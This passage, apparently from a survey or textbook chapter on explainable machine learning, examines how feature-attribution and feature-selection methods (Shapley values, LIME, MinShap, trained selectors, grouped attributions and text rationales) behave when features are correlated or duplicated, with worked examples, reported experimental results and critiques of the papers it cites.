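The Lasso objective does not favor either of two identical features, because the fit depends only on the sum of their weights and the penalty is the same however a positive sum is split between them. In practice, a Lasso tends to keep just one of them, as in the gene-expression test described earlier. It can keep two correlated features if each improves the fit enough to justify its penalty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that a Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation.

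LIME also uses a Lasso, but it removes parts of the instance independently, so features that are copies in the data vary separately in LIME's samples. The regression can therefore distinguish the copies, and it gives each one roughly the weight the model gives it, as marginal removal would.

Shapley values divide credit among correlated features. Under conditional removal, exact copies always get equal scores, even if the model uses only one of them. Under marginal removal, the division depends on the trained model, and so on how training happened to go. Caraker and colleagues explain this for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. If two features carry nearly the same signal and the first tree uses one of them, it removes most of that signal from the remaining errors, so later trees are less likely to use the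 other.

Their formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of ρ, the model uses the favoured one 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, or 5.3 times as often when ρ is 0.9. In their tests at that correlation, the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They expect more even use in a random forest, because its trees train separately.

In the dilution example, the copies' five scores add up to 1, the same score a single feature with a weight of 2 would get. A reader who knew which features were copies could therefore recover the right total by adding their scores, but this method doesn't work for every model. In the earlier two-feature XOR example, each feature scores 0.25. If the data also contain a copy of x1, the output rises by 0.5 as soon as x2 and either copy are known. Feature x2 completes the pair in two-thirds of the orders, so its score rises to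 0.33. The two copies score 0.08 each, which reduces the total credit for x1 from 0.25 to 0.17.

An OR model has the opposite problem. Suppose the model outputs 1 if either x1 or x2 is 1, and in the prediction being explained both are 1. Each feature scores 0.125. With a copy of x1 in the data, each of the three features scores 0.083, so the total for x1 and its copy rises from 0.125 to 0.17.

In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on two informative features, then trained it again after adding two mixtures of those features and two columns of noise. The labels were the same, but the SHAP values changed considerably, and the values of the related features didn't add up to the original ones. Some of the change may have come from retraining, since the new network could have learned a different function.

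Correlation without redundant features had less effect. When Barr and colleagues gave the two informative features a correlation of 0.5, the SHAP values seemed to shrink, mostly because the average output had changed. When they used the uncorrelated data as the reference, the values looked essentially the same as before.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, test an explanation's reliability by how it treats copies. As two features become copies, the explanation should approach the one the method would give if they were merged. This requirement is reasonable, but their test deletes the second copy's score instead of adding it to the first. A method that splits credit between copies can therefore fail even when the total is right, as it is in the dilution example.

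Methods that search for a sufficient subset avoid both crowding and dilution if they use conditional removal, but they have no basis for choosing between copies. In the crowding example, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} both give 5.5. The reported subset may depend on the order in which the search tries features or, in a trained selector, on the random starting weights. A selector trained jointly with its predictor can also leak the label through its choice between copies, by showing x1 for one label and x2 for the other.

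The explanation of the same prediction can therefore be {x1, x3} in one run and {x2, x3} in the next. Both lists are correct, and the difference is harmless if the reader knows that x1 and x2 are copies. It matters more if the two features mean different things to the reader. An applicant whose rejection is explained by her income might respond differently if the explanation named her postcode instead.

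### No ranking is faithful, stable and complete

Retraining the model can also change which of two correlated features ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can avoid this without giving up something else. They consider many models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Each feature j has an importance score φ_j(f) in each model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value over the dataset. They define three properties of a ranking:

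- It is *faithful* to f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one model scores the first higher and at least one scores the second higher.

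A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it places j above k for every model. But at least one model gives k the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

This nearly restates the assumption, since no single order can match two models that disagree about the order. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, so the logic is not in doubt. How often training produces models that disagree remains an open question.

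Caraker and colleagues argue that if training is random and two features are interchangeable, trained models will inevitably disagree about which feature ranks higher. Two features are interchangeable if swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, including their relation to the outcome. Swapping the features' roles in any trained model that scores them differently produces a model that predicts equally well on average but ranks them in the opposite order. The argument depends on models scoring the features differently, and the researchers acknowledge that their proof of this step is informal.

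Correlated features are often not interchangeable, and then their ranking can be stable. In one study of 50 gradient-boosting models trained on a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because their importance differs more. Of the 435 feature pairs, 37% swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons. This share fell to 23% when every model used the same test data, so changes in the test data had caused part of the instability.

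The researchers also simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied how strongly each affected the outcome. The order of the features flipped in 48% of comparisons when their effects were 1.05 and 0.95, but never when they were 1.1 and 0.9. This suggests that a difference of 0.2 is enough to fix the order, but elsewhere the paper gives a threshold of about 0.9 for the same correlation, so the figure is uncertain.

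The argument from swapping doesn't require correlation, because two independent features with exactly equal effects could also change places from one training run to the next. Correlation makes the problem worse because a model can shift weight between the features with little loss of accuracy, which makes the scores vary more.

The theorem applies to close but imperfect substitutes, and to exact copies under marginal removal. It doesn't apply to exact copies under conditional removal, because their scores are equal in every model, so no model ranks either one higher and the Rashomon property fails. Caraker and colleagues conclude that switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't help when two features have equal effects. Their argument is theoretical, since they say the software they tested doesn't exactly implement conditional removal.

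The researchers' own solution is to give up completeness. They train many models, average the SHAP values, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. For worst perimeter and worst area, the order flipped in 45% of comparisons between single models, 30% between averages of 25 models, and none between averages of 50. The last figure may mean little because they had only 50 models, so every average of 50 is the same if no model appears twice in it.

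The average also describes what training tends to produce, but an applicant wants to know why one particular model made its decision. The ranking therefore only has to be faithful to that model. Another training run might have ranked the features differently, but that matters to her only if the bank retrains the model before she applies again.

### Does the result apply to one instance?

The theorem uses importance scores averaged over a dataset, but part of its reasoning also applies to the scores at one instance. If two models rank two features differently at that instance, no single ranking can match both. The argument that such models must exist doesn't carry over, because swapping the features' roles in a model reverses their scores at an instance only if the two features have the same value there. Exact copies always have the same value, but features that are merely correlated may not.

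For example, suppose two linear models use the same two correlated features, which have the same spread. The coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8 in one model and 0.8 and 1.2 in the other, so the first feature is more important overall in one model and the second in the other. For an applicant whose features are 2 and 1 above average, the marginal Shapley values are 2.4 and 0.8 in the first model and 1.6 and 1.2 in the second, so the first feature ranks higher in both.

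The same feature can also matter more overall in two models, yet the features can rank differently for a single applicant. If the coefficients are 1.4 and 0.6 in the first model and 1.6 and 0.4 in the second, the first feature has the larger coefficient in both. But for an applicant whose features are 0.3 and 0.8 above average, the scores are 0.42 and 0.48 in the first model and 0.48 and 0.32 in the second, so the second feature ranks higher in the first model and lower in the second.

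Caraker and colleagues claim that rankings for single instances are, on average, at least as unstable as the overall ranking, because averaging scores over many instances can only reduce how much they vary between models. This is correct for the variance if the choice of instance is independent of the training seed. But whether two features swap places also depends on the gap between their scores, and Caraker and colleagues assume that averaging does not change this gap. The gap can be wide for one applicant and almost zero for another, as in the linear examples, so the argument does not prove the claim for individual explanations.

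Their figures for loan refusals are more relevant here. When they varied the correlation between features in a credit model, 20% of refusal reasons changed from one trained model to another at a correlation of 0.3, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. Explanations of individual predictions can therefore also be unstable, but the instability doesn't rise steadily with correlation.

A short list is also less sensitive than a full ranking to swaps between correlated features. If two correlated features swap ranks, the reader sees different features only if one was on the list and the other wasn't.

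### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* changes how Shapley values combine a feature's contributions. Instead of averaging them, the method takes the smallest:

φ_j^min = min over S of [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)],

where S runs over the sets of other features and V(S) is the value of a set. In the paper's main version, V measures how well the features in S predict the outcome across the whole dataset. A feature that adds nothing to even one set scores zero.

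The paper's example is the chain described earlier, from x1 through x2 and x3 to the outcome. Each step adds random noise with variance 1. The table shows how much each feature reduces the squared prediction error in each order.

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
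| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only x3 has a positive minimum, so MinShap drops the two redundant features.

The method relies on *null monotonicity*, which means that if a feature adds nothing to a set, it adds nothing to any larger set that contains it. Under this condition, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature is redundant given all the others. One could test for this redundancy by leaving out one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. The paper notes that such tests can be unreliable when features depend strongly on each other, and it uses each feature's contributions to many different sets to make the selection more stable.

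XOR violates null monotonicity because each feature adds nothing until the other is known. Each feature's minimum contribution is therefore zero, so MinShap would discard both, even though the output depends only on them.

MinShap stops exact copies from crowding the list, but it can also remove their shared signal completely, even though they satisfy the condition. Each copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero. In the crowding example, MinShap would keep only x3, which gives an output of 3.5, while x1 alone would have given 4.75. The paper's target is the set of features that each add something when all the others are present. This matches the smallest predictive set only if that smallest set is unique, which it isn't when there are copies.

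Applying the same idea to one prediction is also difficult because some features are evidence against the prediction. Such a feature can lower the output, so its smallest contribution may be negative, and a minimum of zero then no longer separates redundant features from useful ones.

### Selectors on correlated data

Ellinson and colleagues tested whether trained selectors can still find the right features when the features are correlated. They repeated the Syn1–Syn6 tasks with the same correlation between every pair of the 11 features, raising it from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Hide&Seek had the highest average F1 score at every level.

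They also checked how often each method listed the switch feature in Syn4–Syn6. Hide&Seek listed it for at least 99.4% of instances at every level of correlation, and REAL-X for at least 96.7%. L2X's rate stayed between 54% and 61%. INVASE's ranged from 6% at a correlation of 0.1 to 84% at 0.9, but each figure comes from a single run per task, so some of this variation is probably chance. LIME's rate rose from 18% with independent features to 88% at a correlation of 0.9.

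These features are correlated but not redundant. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the other ten features leave about 11% of each feature's variance unexplained. The experiment therefore shows whether a selector can find the features in the formula among others correlated with them, but not how it handles exact copies.

When features are correlated, Hide&Seek's random replacement values can create combinations that never occur in real data. A predictor might learn to recognise these combinations and so detect which features the selector hid. Ellinson and colleagues tried replacing the values with *knockoffs*, artificial features designed to preserve the correlations in the data, but these did no better than ordinary random values. On Syn6 with independent features, for example, the true positive rate was 89% with knockoffs and 98% with random values.

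For a more realistic test, the researchers used records of 30,000 credit card customers. The features included monthly bills and payments, many of which were highly correlated. The customer's age was the switch feature. They generated the labels from the Syn1–Syn6 formulas so they would know which features were relevant. The table gives the median F1 score over 20 runs.

| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
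|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Syn2 | 67% | 100% | 59% |
| Syn3 | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| Syn4 | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Syn5 | 81% | 74% | 66% |
| Syn6 | 71% | 62% | 52% |

INVASE was slightly better than Hide&Seek on Syn1 and much better on Syn2, where it found every relevant feature and listed no others. On Syn2, Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of those it listed were irrelevant. Hide&Seek did best on the three tasks with a switch feature, but 28% to 39% of the features it listed there were irrelevant, compared with 3% to 4% in the original tasks, where the features were independent.

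Similarity between the monthly bills may explain Hide&Seek's weak results. If the researchers assigned the columns in the order they list them, the four relevant features in Syn2 are bills from consecutive months. Hide&Seek's three lowest scores are on Syn2, Syn4 and Syn6, the tasks that use those four bills. One month's bill is often close to the next, so a selector trained to keep its list short can omit some bills, or choose a neighbouring month, without losing much accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because INVASE selected exactly the right bills in Syn2.

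Hide&Seek's predictions fit this account. On Syn2, its predictor ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 88.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for INVASE, even though its feature lists matched the formula less well. The F1 score counts a neighbouring month's bill as an error, but a reader who saw that bill would learn nearly the same thing about the customer.

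## Reporting groups of features or several alternative subsets

When a short list includes one month's bill, the reader can't tell that the next month's bill would have done nearly as well. An explanation can show this and stay short by grouping similar features into one item, or by reporting several subsets that are each enough for the prediction.

### Scoring a group as one item

If the groups are known, a method can treat each group as a single feature and add or remove all its members at once. In the crowding example, where x1 and its copy filled the top-two list, the merged pair has a Shapley value of 2, while x3 keeps its value of 0.75. The top two items now include x3 and give the full output. In the dilution example, the five copies, none of which made the list separately, become one item that ranks first with a score of 1.

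Merging features before scoring also works in cases where adding their scores afterwards fails. In the XOR example with a copy of x1, the merged pair scores 0.25, the full credit x1 would get without the copy.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, applied this to refused credit applications, which US lenders must explain. Their method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the features, measuring risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features, nine of which fell into four correlated groups. The table shows the shares for one applicant with an 86% predicted risk of default.

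| Item | Features scored separately | Features merged |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (three features) | 31.3%, 16.6% and 28.9% | 75.7% |
| Length of credit history | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (two features) | 0.5% and −3.4% | −5.5% |
| Credit utilisation (two features) | 0.0% and −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Credit inquiries (two features) | 0% and 0% | 0% |

A top-two list of separate features would name two measures of late payment and leave out the length of the credit history. Listing the top two groups instead includes both late payment and the length of the credit history. As the balances show, a group's merged share is not just the sum of its features' separate shares. The merged calculation changes the features in a group together, so it never combines one applicant's card balance with the other's total debt. Nair and colleagues point out that such combinations may lie outside the data, where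 the model is unreliable.

A group's score doesn't show which of its members the model uses. If the model is f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1, the pair gets all the credit even though f doesn't depend on x2. A single score also doesn't show whether members push the prediction in opposite directions, as the two balances did when scored separately.

BlockCIR, a method from Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, accepts groups from an expert or from a clustering algorithm. It ranks features over a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain single predictions, but it handles copies in a simple way. For each row of data, it multiplies a feature's deviation from its typical value by the output's deviation. The product is positive when the two move in the same direction. The score of a group is

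½·(1 + N/D),

where N is the sum of these products over all rows and members, and D is the sum of their absolute values. Adding a copy to a group of identical features increases N and D in the same proportion, so the number of copies doesn't affect the score.

But if a group contains a feature and its mirror image, such as the used and unused parts of a fixed credit limit, N is zero and the group scores 0.5, the same as pure noise, even if it determines the output. A pair of XOR features also scores 0.5. In Sengupta and colleagues' own test of the top eight features, the single-feature version of the score was the weakest of seven rankings. Its average accuracy on classification tasks was 62%, compared with 73% to 77% for the others.

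### Learning the groups for each instance

The right groups can differ between instances. For example, different pixels belong together in a picture of a shoe than in a picture of a shirt. Masoomi and colleagues therefore train networks to form the groups and choose among them separately for each instance.

1. One network reads the instance x and produces a *group matrix* G, with a row for each of k groups and a column for each feature. Each column contains a single 1, which assigns the feature to a group, and zeros elsewhere.
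2. Multiplying G by x gives the total of the features in each group.
3. Another network reads the totals and produces a *group selector* s, a list of k zeros and ones that marks the m most important groups.
4. The method gives every feature its group's total in place of its own value. The result is X̂ if all groups are kept, and X̄ if the unselected groups are set to zero.

For example, suppose the features are 2, 2, 5 and 4, and the groups are the first two and the last two. The totals are 4 and 9, so X̂ is (4, 4, 9, 9). If s selects only the first group, X̄ is (4, 4, 0, 0).

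Training maximises

I(X̂; X) + λ·I(X̄; Y).

The first term rewards groups from which the original features can be recovered, which favours grouping features that are redundant with each other. The second rewards selecting groups that predict the label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term can be computed directly, so one additional network learns to reconstruct x from X̂ and another learns to predict the label from X̄. All the networks train together, using the Gumbel-softmax trick as L2X does.

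The user has to choose k, the number of groups. Masoomi and colleagues prove that some grouping keeps all the information about the label if k is at least the number of relevant features, plus one if there are also irrelevant features. A feature is relevant if it carries information about the label, alone or in combination with others. One such grouping gives each relevant feature its own group and puts the rest in another, but it doesn't group any of the relevant features together.

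The paper calls this number a lower bound, but the theorem shows only that this many groups are enough, not that fewer would fail. Two copies can share a group without loss, since their total is twice the value of either. In one synthetic test, the label depended on four features in two correlated pairs, and six other features were noise. The formula gives five groups, but the method classified every test instance correctly with three.

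The researchers also mixed instances with different groupings. In half of them, feature 1 was correlated with 2 and feature 3 with 4, while in the other half, 1 was correlated with 3 and 2 with 4. Their method's accuracy was 98.7% to 100% on three labelling rules, compared with 88% to 99.7% for L2X and 74% to 86% for INVASE.

For images, they divided the pixels into two groups and kept one. The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers.

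| Images | Grouping | L2X | SHAP | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| All ten digits | 91.6% | 80.5% | 90.8% | 77.9% |
| Clothing | 94.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 89.6% |

In the paper's examples, the selected group has the shape of the digit or garment, while it is hard to see why the pixels chosen by L2X and SHAP matter. Masoomi and colleagues take this as a sign that capturing redundancy makes explanations easier to interpret.

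The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. When only one group is kept, every selected pixel is set to the group's total and every other pixel to zero, so the classifier receives only a silhouette and one number. That number is hardly enough to distinguish ten digits, so the classifier must rely mostly on which pixels were selected, which is leakage. The leak does little harm here because a person can also recognize an 8 from its silhouette, but a person would not see the same kind of code in a table of gene measurements.

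The gene-expression test used 439 genes from 1,907 people to predict whether each person smoked. The grouping method was the most accurate for every number of selected genes shown, and it beat a Lasso that used groups defined by biologists. The grouping method also tended to select different genes for smokers and non-smokers. That could reflect a real biological difference, but a selector that was encoding the label would also select different genes for the two groups.

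A separate analysis gives some support to the biological reading. Twenty known sets of immune-related genes were over-represented among the genes selected most often for smokers, and none among those selected most often for non-smokers. The selection for smokers was therefore probably not arbitrary, though leakage may still have raised the accuracy. The method learned from true labels, so its groups explain the data. Masoomi and colleagues leave explaining an existing model to future work.

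### Choosing regions of an image

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often belong to the same part of an object, so they form a natural group. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show why selecting single pixels can be a poor way to shorten an explanation. A classifier they trained on an evenly spaced fifth of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for complete images. A mask can therefore hide 80% of the pixels and preserve the prediction without the reader learning anything from it.

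The P2P method first uses a standard algorithm to divide each image into about 100 regions that follow its visible contours. A selector then keeps or hides whole regions, and a classifier predicts the label from what is left. The penalty depends on the total area kept, because a penalty on the number of regions would favour large ones. For each image, P2P gradually raises the permitted area until the classifier reaches a required confidence, which was 80% on ImageNet and 99% on the other datasets.

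P2P kept about 20% of each CIFAR-10 image on average and reached 94.5% accuracy. On ImageNet it kept half of each image and reached 68.7%, less than the 70.7% for an evenly spaced mask of the same size. However, on a set of everyday scenes, 47% of the area P2P selected lay on the labelled object, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for a random selection.

Selecting regions doesn't prevent leakage, because the selector and classifier train together and the choice among 100 regions can still serve as a code for the class. Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested whether the selected regions drive the prediction by revealing them step by step to P2P's own classifier, but a classifier that had learned such a code could pass that test. The object scores are better evidence that the selections mean something to a person, although the background may also contain information useful for the prediction.

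### Several subsets that are each enough

Grouping features works best when each feature can replace another on its own. When the alternatives are whole combinations of features, such as two separate phrases in a review, it is clearer to list each combination.

Carter and colleagues find such alternatives by repeating their backward selection. After finding one sufficient subset, they mask it permanently and search the remaining features, stopping when those can't reach the threshold τ. Each subset reaches τ with everything else masked, and masking all the subsets brings the output below τ. They don't let subsets share features, so that the search stays feasible and the collection stays short, with at most p subsets for p features.

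The number of subsets is also informative. One beer review contained three separate subsets for a positive aroma rating, while most of the DNA sequences in the same study had only one subset for predicted protein binding. The collection of subsets can also reveal tampering. When the researchers altered a handwritten 9 so that the network classified it as a 4, the change was hard to see in the image, but the subsets resembled those of ordinary 4s.

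The ban on shared features can hide an alternative. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a model that rates only the taste of a beer. It outputs 0.6 for the review "Tastes good, refreshing", and "Tastes" with either adjective would be enough for that score, so the minimal subsets are {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. Once the search has masked "Tastes" and "good", the word "refreshing" no longer refers to taste and the output is 0. The collection therefore contains only one subset, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on "good".

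Camburu considers the complete set of minimal subsets ideal, but warns that some may be artefacts of removing features. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If we hide "smell" and the first "amazing", the model attaches the second "amazing" to the taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a minimal subset, although the model didn't use that pair for the full review. The Shapley values do distinguish the two occurrences of "amazing", at 0.42 and 0.08.

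### When there are too many to list

The complete set of minimal subsets can also be very large. Suppose the input records each of n facts in two columns, and the model outputs 1 exactly when at least one column in every pair is 1. When every column is 1, a minimal subset contains one column from each pair. This gives 2^n minimal subsets, or 1,024 for ten pairs and over a million for twenty. Carter and colleagues' procedure would return only two, because the first subset uses up one column from each pair and the second takes the others.

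A compact way to summarize several minimal subsets is to list the features that are in *every* subset and those that are in only *some*. For the taste review, "Tastes" is in every subset, and "good" and "refreshing" are each in one. With formal sufficiency, where a subset must guarantee the prediction, the first list takes only one check per feature, which is whether the prediction can change when that feature is free to vary and all the others are held fixed. If it can, no subset without the feature is sufficient, so every minimal subset contains it. If it can't, the other features are sufficient, so some minimal subset leaves this one out. Finding the features that are in at least one minimal subset has no such shortcut, because it may require finding a minimal subset that contains the feature.

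This summary doesn't show which columns combine to form a subset. In the model with five pairs of columns, no column is in every subset and all ten are in some. The same is true of a model that outputs 1 when *any* five of ten columns are 1. The first model has 32 minimal subsets and the second has 252, but for either model, a search for subsets that share no columns would find two, each with five columns. A better summary of the first model is "one from each of these five pairs", which takes five lines and loses nothing. It reports groups and adds that one member of each is enough.

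### What the model used, and what to change

A list of alternative subsets can mislead readers who want to know what the model used, because it can include features the model ignored. The earlier film-review model outputs 0.9 for "very good" and uses "nice" only if "very good" is absent. If τ is 0.65, the collection for a review with both phrases includes {"nice"}, because that word alone gives 0.7. But the model didn't use "nice" for this review. Groups can mislead in a similar way by crediting unused copies. Auditors are better served by a list of each group's members with their scores under marginal removal, which show whether the model responds to each one.

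Someone who wants to change a decision needs the alternative subsets more. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a short credit history who also has either a low income or high debts, and an applicant has all three problems. The minimal sufficient subsets are history with income, and history with debts. If the bank reports only the first, she may raise her income and be refused again because of her debts. To change the decision, she has to change at least one feature in every sufficient subset, either by building a longer credit history or by both raising her income and reducing her debts. Only a feature that appears in every subset could change the decision alone. If several subsets have no features in common with each other, an applicant needs to make at least one change for each.

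Groups help when their features would change together in real life, or when no single feature is enough. Nair and colleagues accept applicants with a default risk of up to 25%, so the log-odds for the applicant with a risk of 86% must fall by about 2.9. The three late-payment features together account for 4.5, but the largest accounts for only 1.9. Clearing all three would probably be enough, while clearing just one probably wouldn't. These figures are averages over orders, so they only approximate the effect of a real change. The applicant could pay the overdue amount at once, but the count of late accounts over the past year would take time to fall.

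Shares of the gap to a reference applicant can also exaggerate what someone has to do. Another applicant in the same study has a risk of 29%, compared with under 2% for the reference applicant. Her log-odds are 3.2 above the reference but only 0.2 above the limit for acceptance. The length of her credit history accounts for 59% of the gap to the reference, and credit inquiries account for 36%, or about 1.2 in log-odds. Fewer inquiries would therefore probably get her accepted, even though inquiries are second on the list. Nair and colleagues mention that the reference could instead be the nearest point at which the model would accept her, changing only the features she can control. That reference suits her question better.

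## Choosing words and passages in text

Short explanations are harder to produce when the features are words. A review can contain hundreds of words, and a language model prompt many thousands. A word's effect often depends on its neighbours, as in "not bad", so removing one word can change the meaning of another. Ten scattered words can also be hard to interpret, even if they determine the prediction. Methods for text therefore tend to favour runs of consecutive words or treat whole sentences as features.

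### Extracting a rationale

Two years before L2X, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector (which they call the generator) and a predictor (the encoder) together to find *rationales*, short pieces of a text that are enough for the prediction. The training data contain labels but no examples of good rationales.

The selector sets z_t to 1 if it picks word t and to 0 otherwise. The predictor sees only the selected words, and training minimises the average of

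(prediction error)² + λ₁·Σ z_t + λ₂·Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The first penalty, weighted by λ₁, increases with the number of selected words. The second, weighted by λ₂, increases with the number of switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. A six-word phrase in the middle of a review involves two switches, while six isolated words involve twelve. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the reviews, so the total penalty is 10λ₁ for the phrase and 30λ₁ for the isolated words.

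One version of the selector decides on each word independently, and another takes its earlier choices into account. Both learn by trying random selections and making those with lower loss more likely, as INVASE later did.

The main test used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence described. The table gives the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. The methods selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

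| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector that uses its earlier choices | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Selector with independent choices | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear model of words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

This test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, and missing a relevant phrase doesn't lower a rationale's score. Ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, which the researchers thought could confuse the model, so they also made the task easier by training it on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

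In a second test, they used rationales to search for similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Searching with the rationales, which were about 12% of the text, gave a mean average precision (a measure of how highly the search ranks the right results) of 54.6%. This was slightly better than searching with the full question bodies they came from (53.0%), but worse than searching with the human-written titles alone (60.0%).

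Training the selector and predictor together makes leakage possible here too. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn that this joint training can create a false link between the selected words and the label that is absent from the original data. Their method, A2I, uses adversarial attacks to find these links and trains the predictor not to learn them.

### Misleading words and missing phrases

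Training a model to select rationales that predict the label amounts to maximising the mutual information between rationale and label. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) points out that several parts of a text can be highly correlated with the label even when only one plausibly explains it. For example, a beer from a good brewery tends to both look and taste good, so comments about its taste help predict the rating for its appearance.

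*Invariant Rationalization* penalizes words whose relation to the label changes between parts of the data. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object that dividing the data suitably requires knowing a lot about the misleading words in advance. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) instead adds altered texts to the training data to weaken the link between misleading words and the label.

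Liu, Deng and colleagues instead abandon mutual information as the selector's goal. Their method, MRD, removes the rationale Z from the text X and maximises the change in the prediction:

KL(p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | X without Z)).

If the comments about appearance determine the appearance rating, removing the comments about taste changes nothing, so the selector gains no more from choosing them than from choosing random words. When the goal is to maximize mutual information, the selector does gain something from choosing the comments about taste.

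The researchers compared the selected words with rationales marked by people. The table gives F1 scores for the palate ratings.

| Share of words selected | Mutual information | Best earlier method | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 52.4% | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| about 20% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| about 30% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 43.0% |

MRD's advantage over the best earlier method disappears as the rationale gets longer. Even for short rationales, MRD isn't always better. On reviews of hotel cleanliness, with about 10% of the words selected, it scored 36.6%, compared with 37.6% for an earlier method.

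MRD in effect looks for necessary words, so it has trouble when a text repeats its evidence. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough for a positive prediction. MRD gives almost no reward for selecting one half, because the other half preserves the prediction. Mutual information gives nearly the full reward for whichever half is selected first and almost nothing more for adding the other.

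The 2025 paper treats the small reward for finding the second half of a rationale as a flaw in mutual information. The researchers took human-marked rationales from beer reviews and replaced some of the words with random ones from the same review. Once more than 60% of the original words were in place, restoring the rest reduced the predictor's error much more slowly. A selector that learns from this error therefore gains little from finding the rest of the rationale.

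Their alternative, N2R, trains the selector to choose words that the predictor's network represents with as long a vector as possible. The idea is that patterns the network has learned to use produce long vectors, while unfamiliar or irrelevant words produce vectors close to zero. In the experiment with replaced words, the vector's length grew faster as more of the rationale returned. The table gives F1 scores with about 15% of the words selected.

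| Reviews | Mutual information | A2I | N2R | N2R with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Beer aroma | 65.8% | 67.6% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Hotel service | 46.8% | 47.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 40.4% |

If the explanation is meant to be the shortest sufficient subset, it is right to omit the second half of the food review. Annotators mark every relevant phrase, though, so the omission lowers the F1 score. These scores measure agreement with people, and a method can raise them without describing the network's prediction any better.

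MRD also lacks an advantage of the original design, where the prediction has to come from the selected words. MRD does not ensure this because its predictor trains on the complete text and on the text without the rationale, but never on the rationale alone.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The ERASER scores described earlier test a list of words against the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020, defining sufficiency as f(x) − F(x_S) and comprehensiveness as f(x) − F(x_R), where f(x) is the model's probability for its predicted label, S is the listed words and R is the rest. A good list has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign. Removing words here usually means deleting them.

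For example, suppose a classifier gives the food review a 95% probability of being positive, gives either half alone 93%, and gives a blank text 50%. Listing one half gives a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.02. Listing both halves gives 0 and 0.45. Low comprehensiveness alone could mean that the listed words don't matter, but if sufficiency is also near 0, it suggests that other words carry the same signal, unless the classifier would be just as confident about a blank text.

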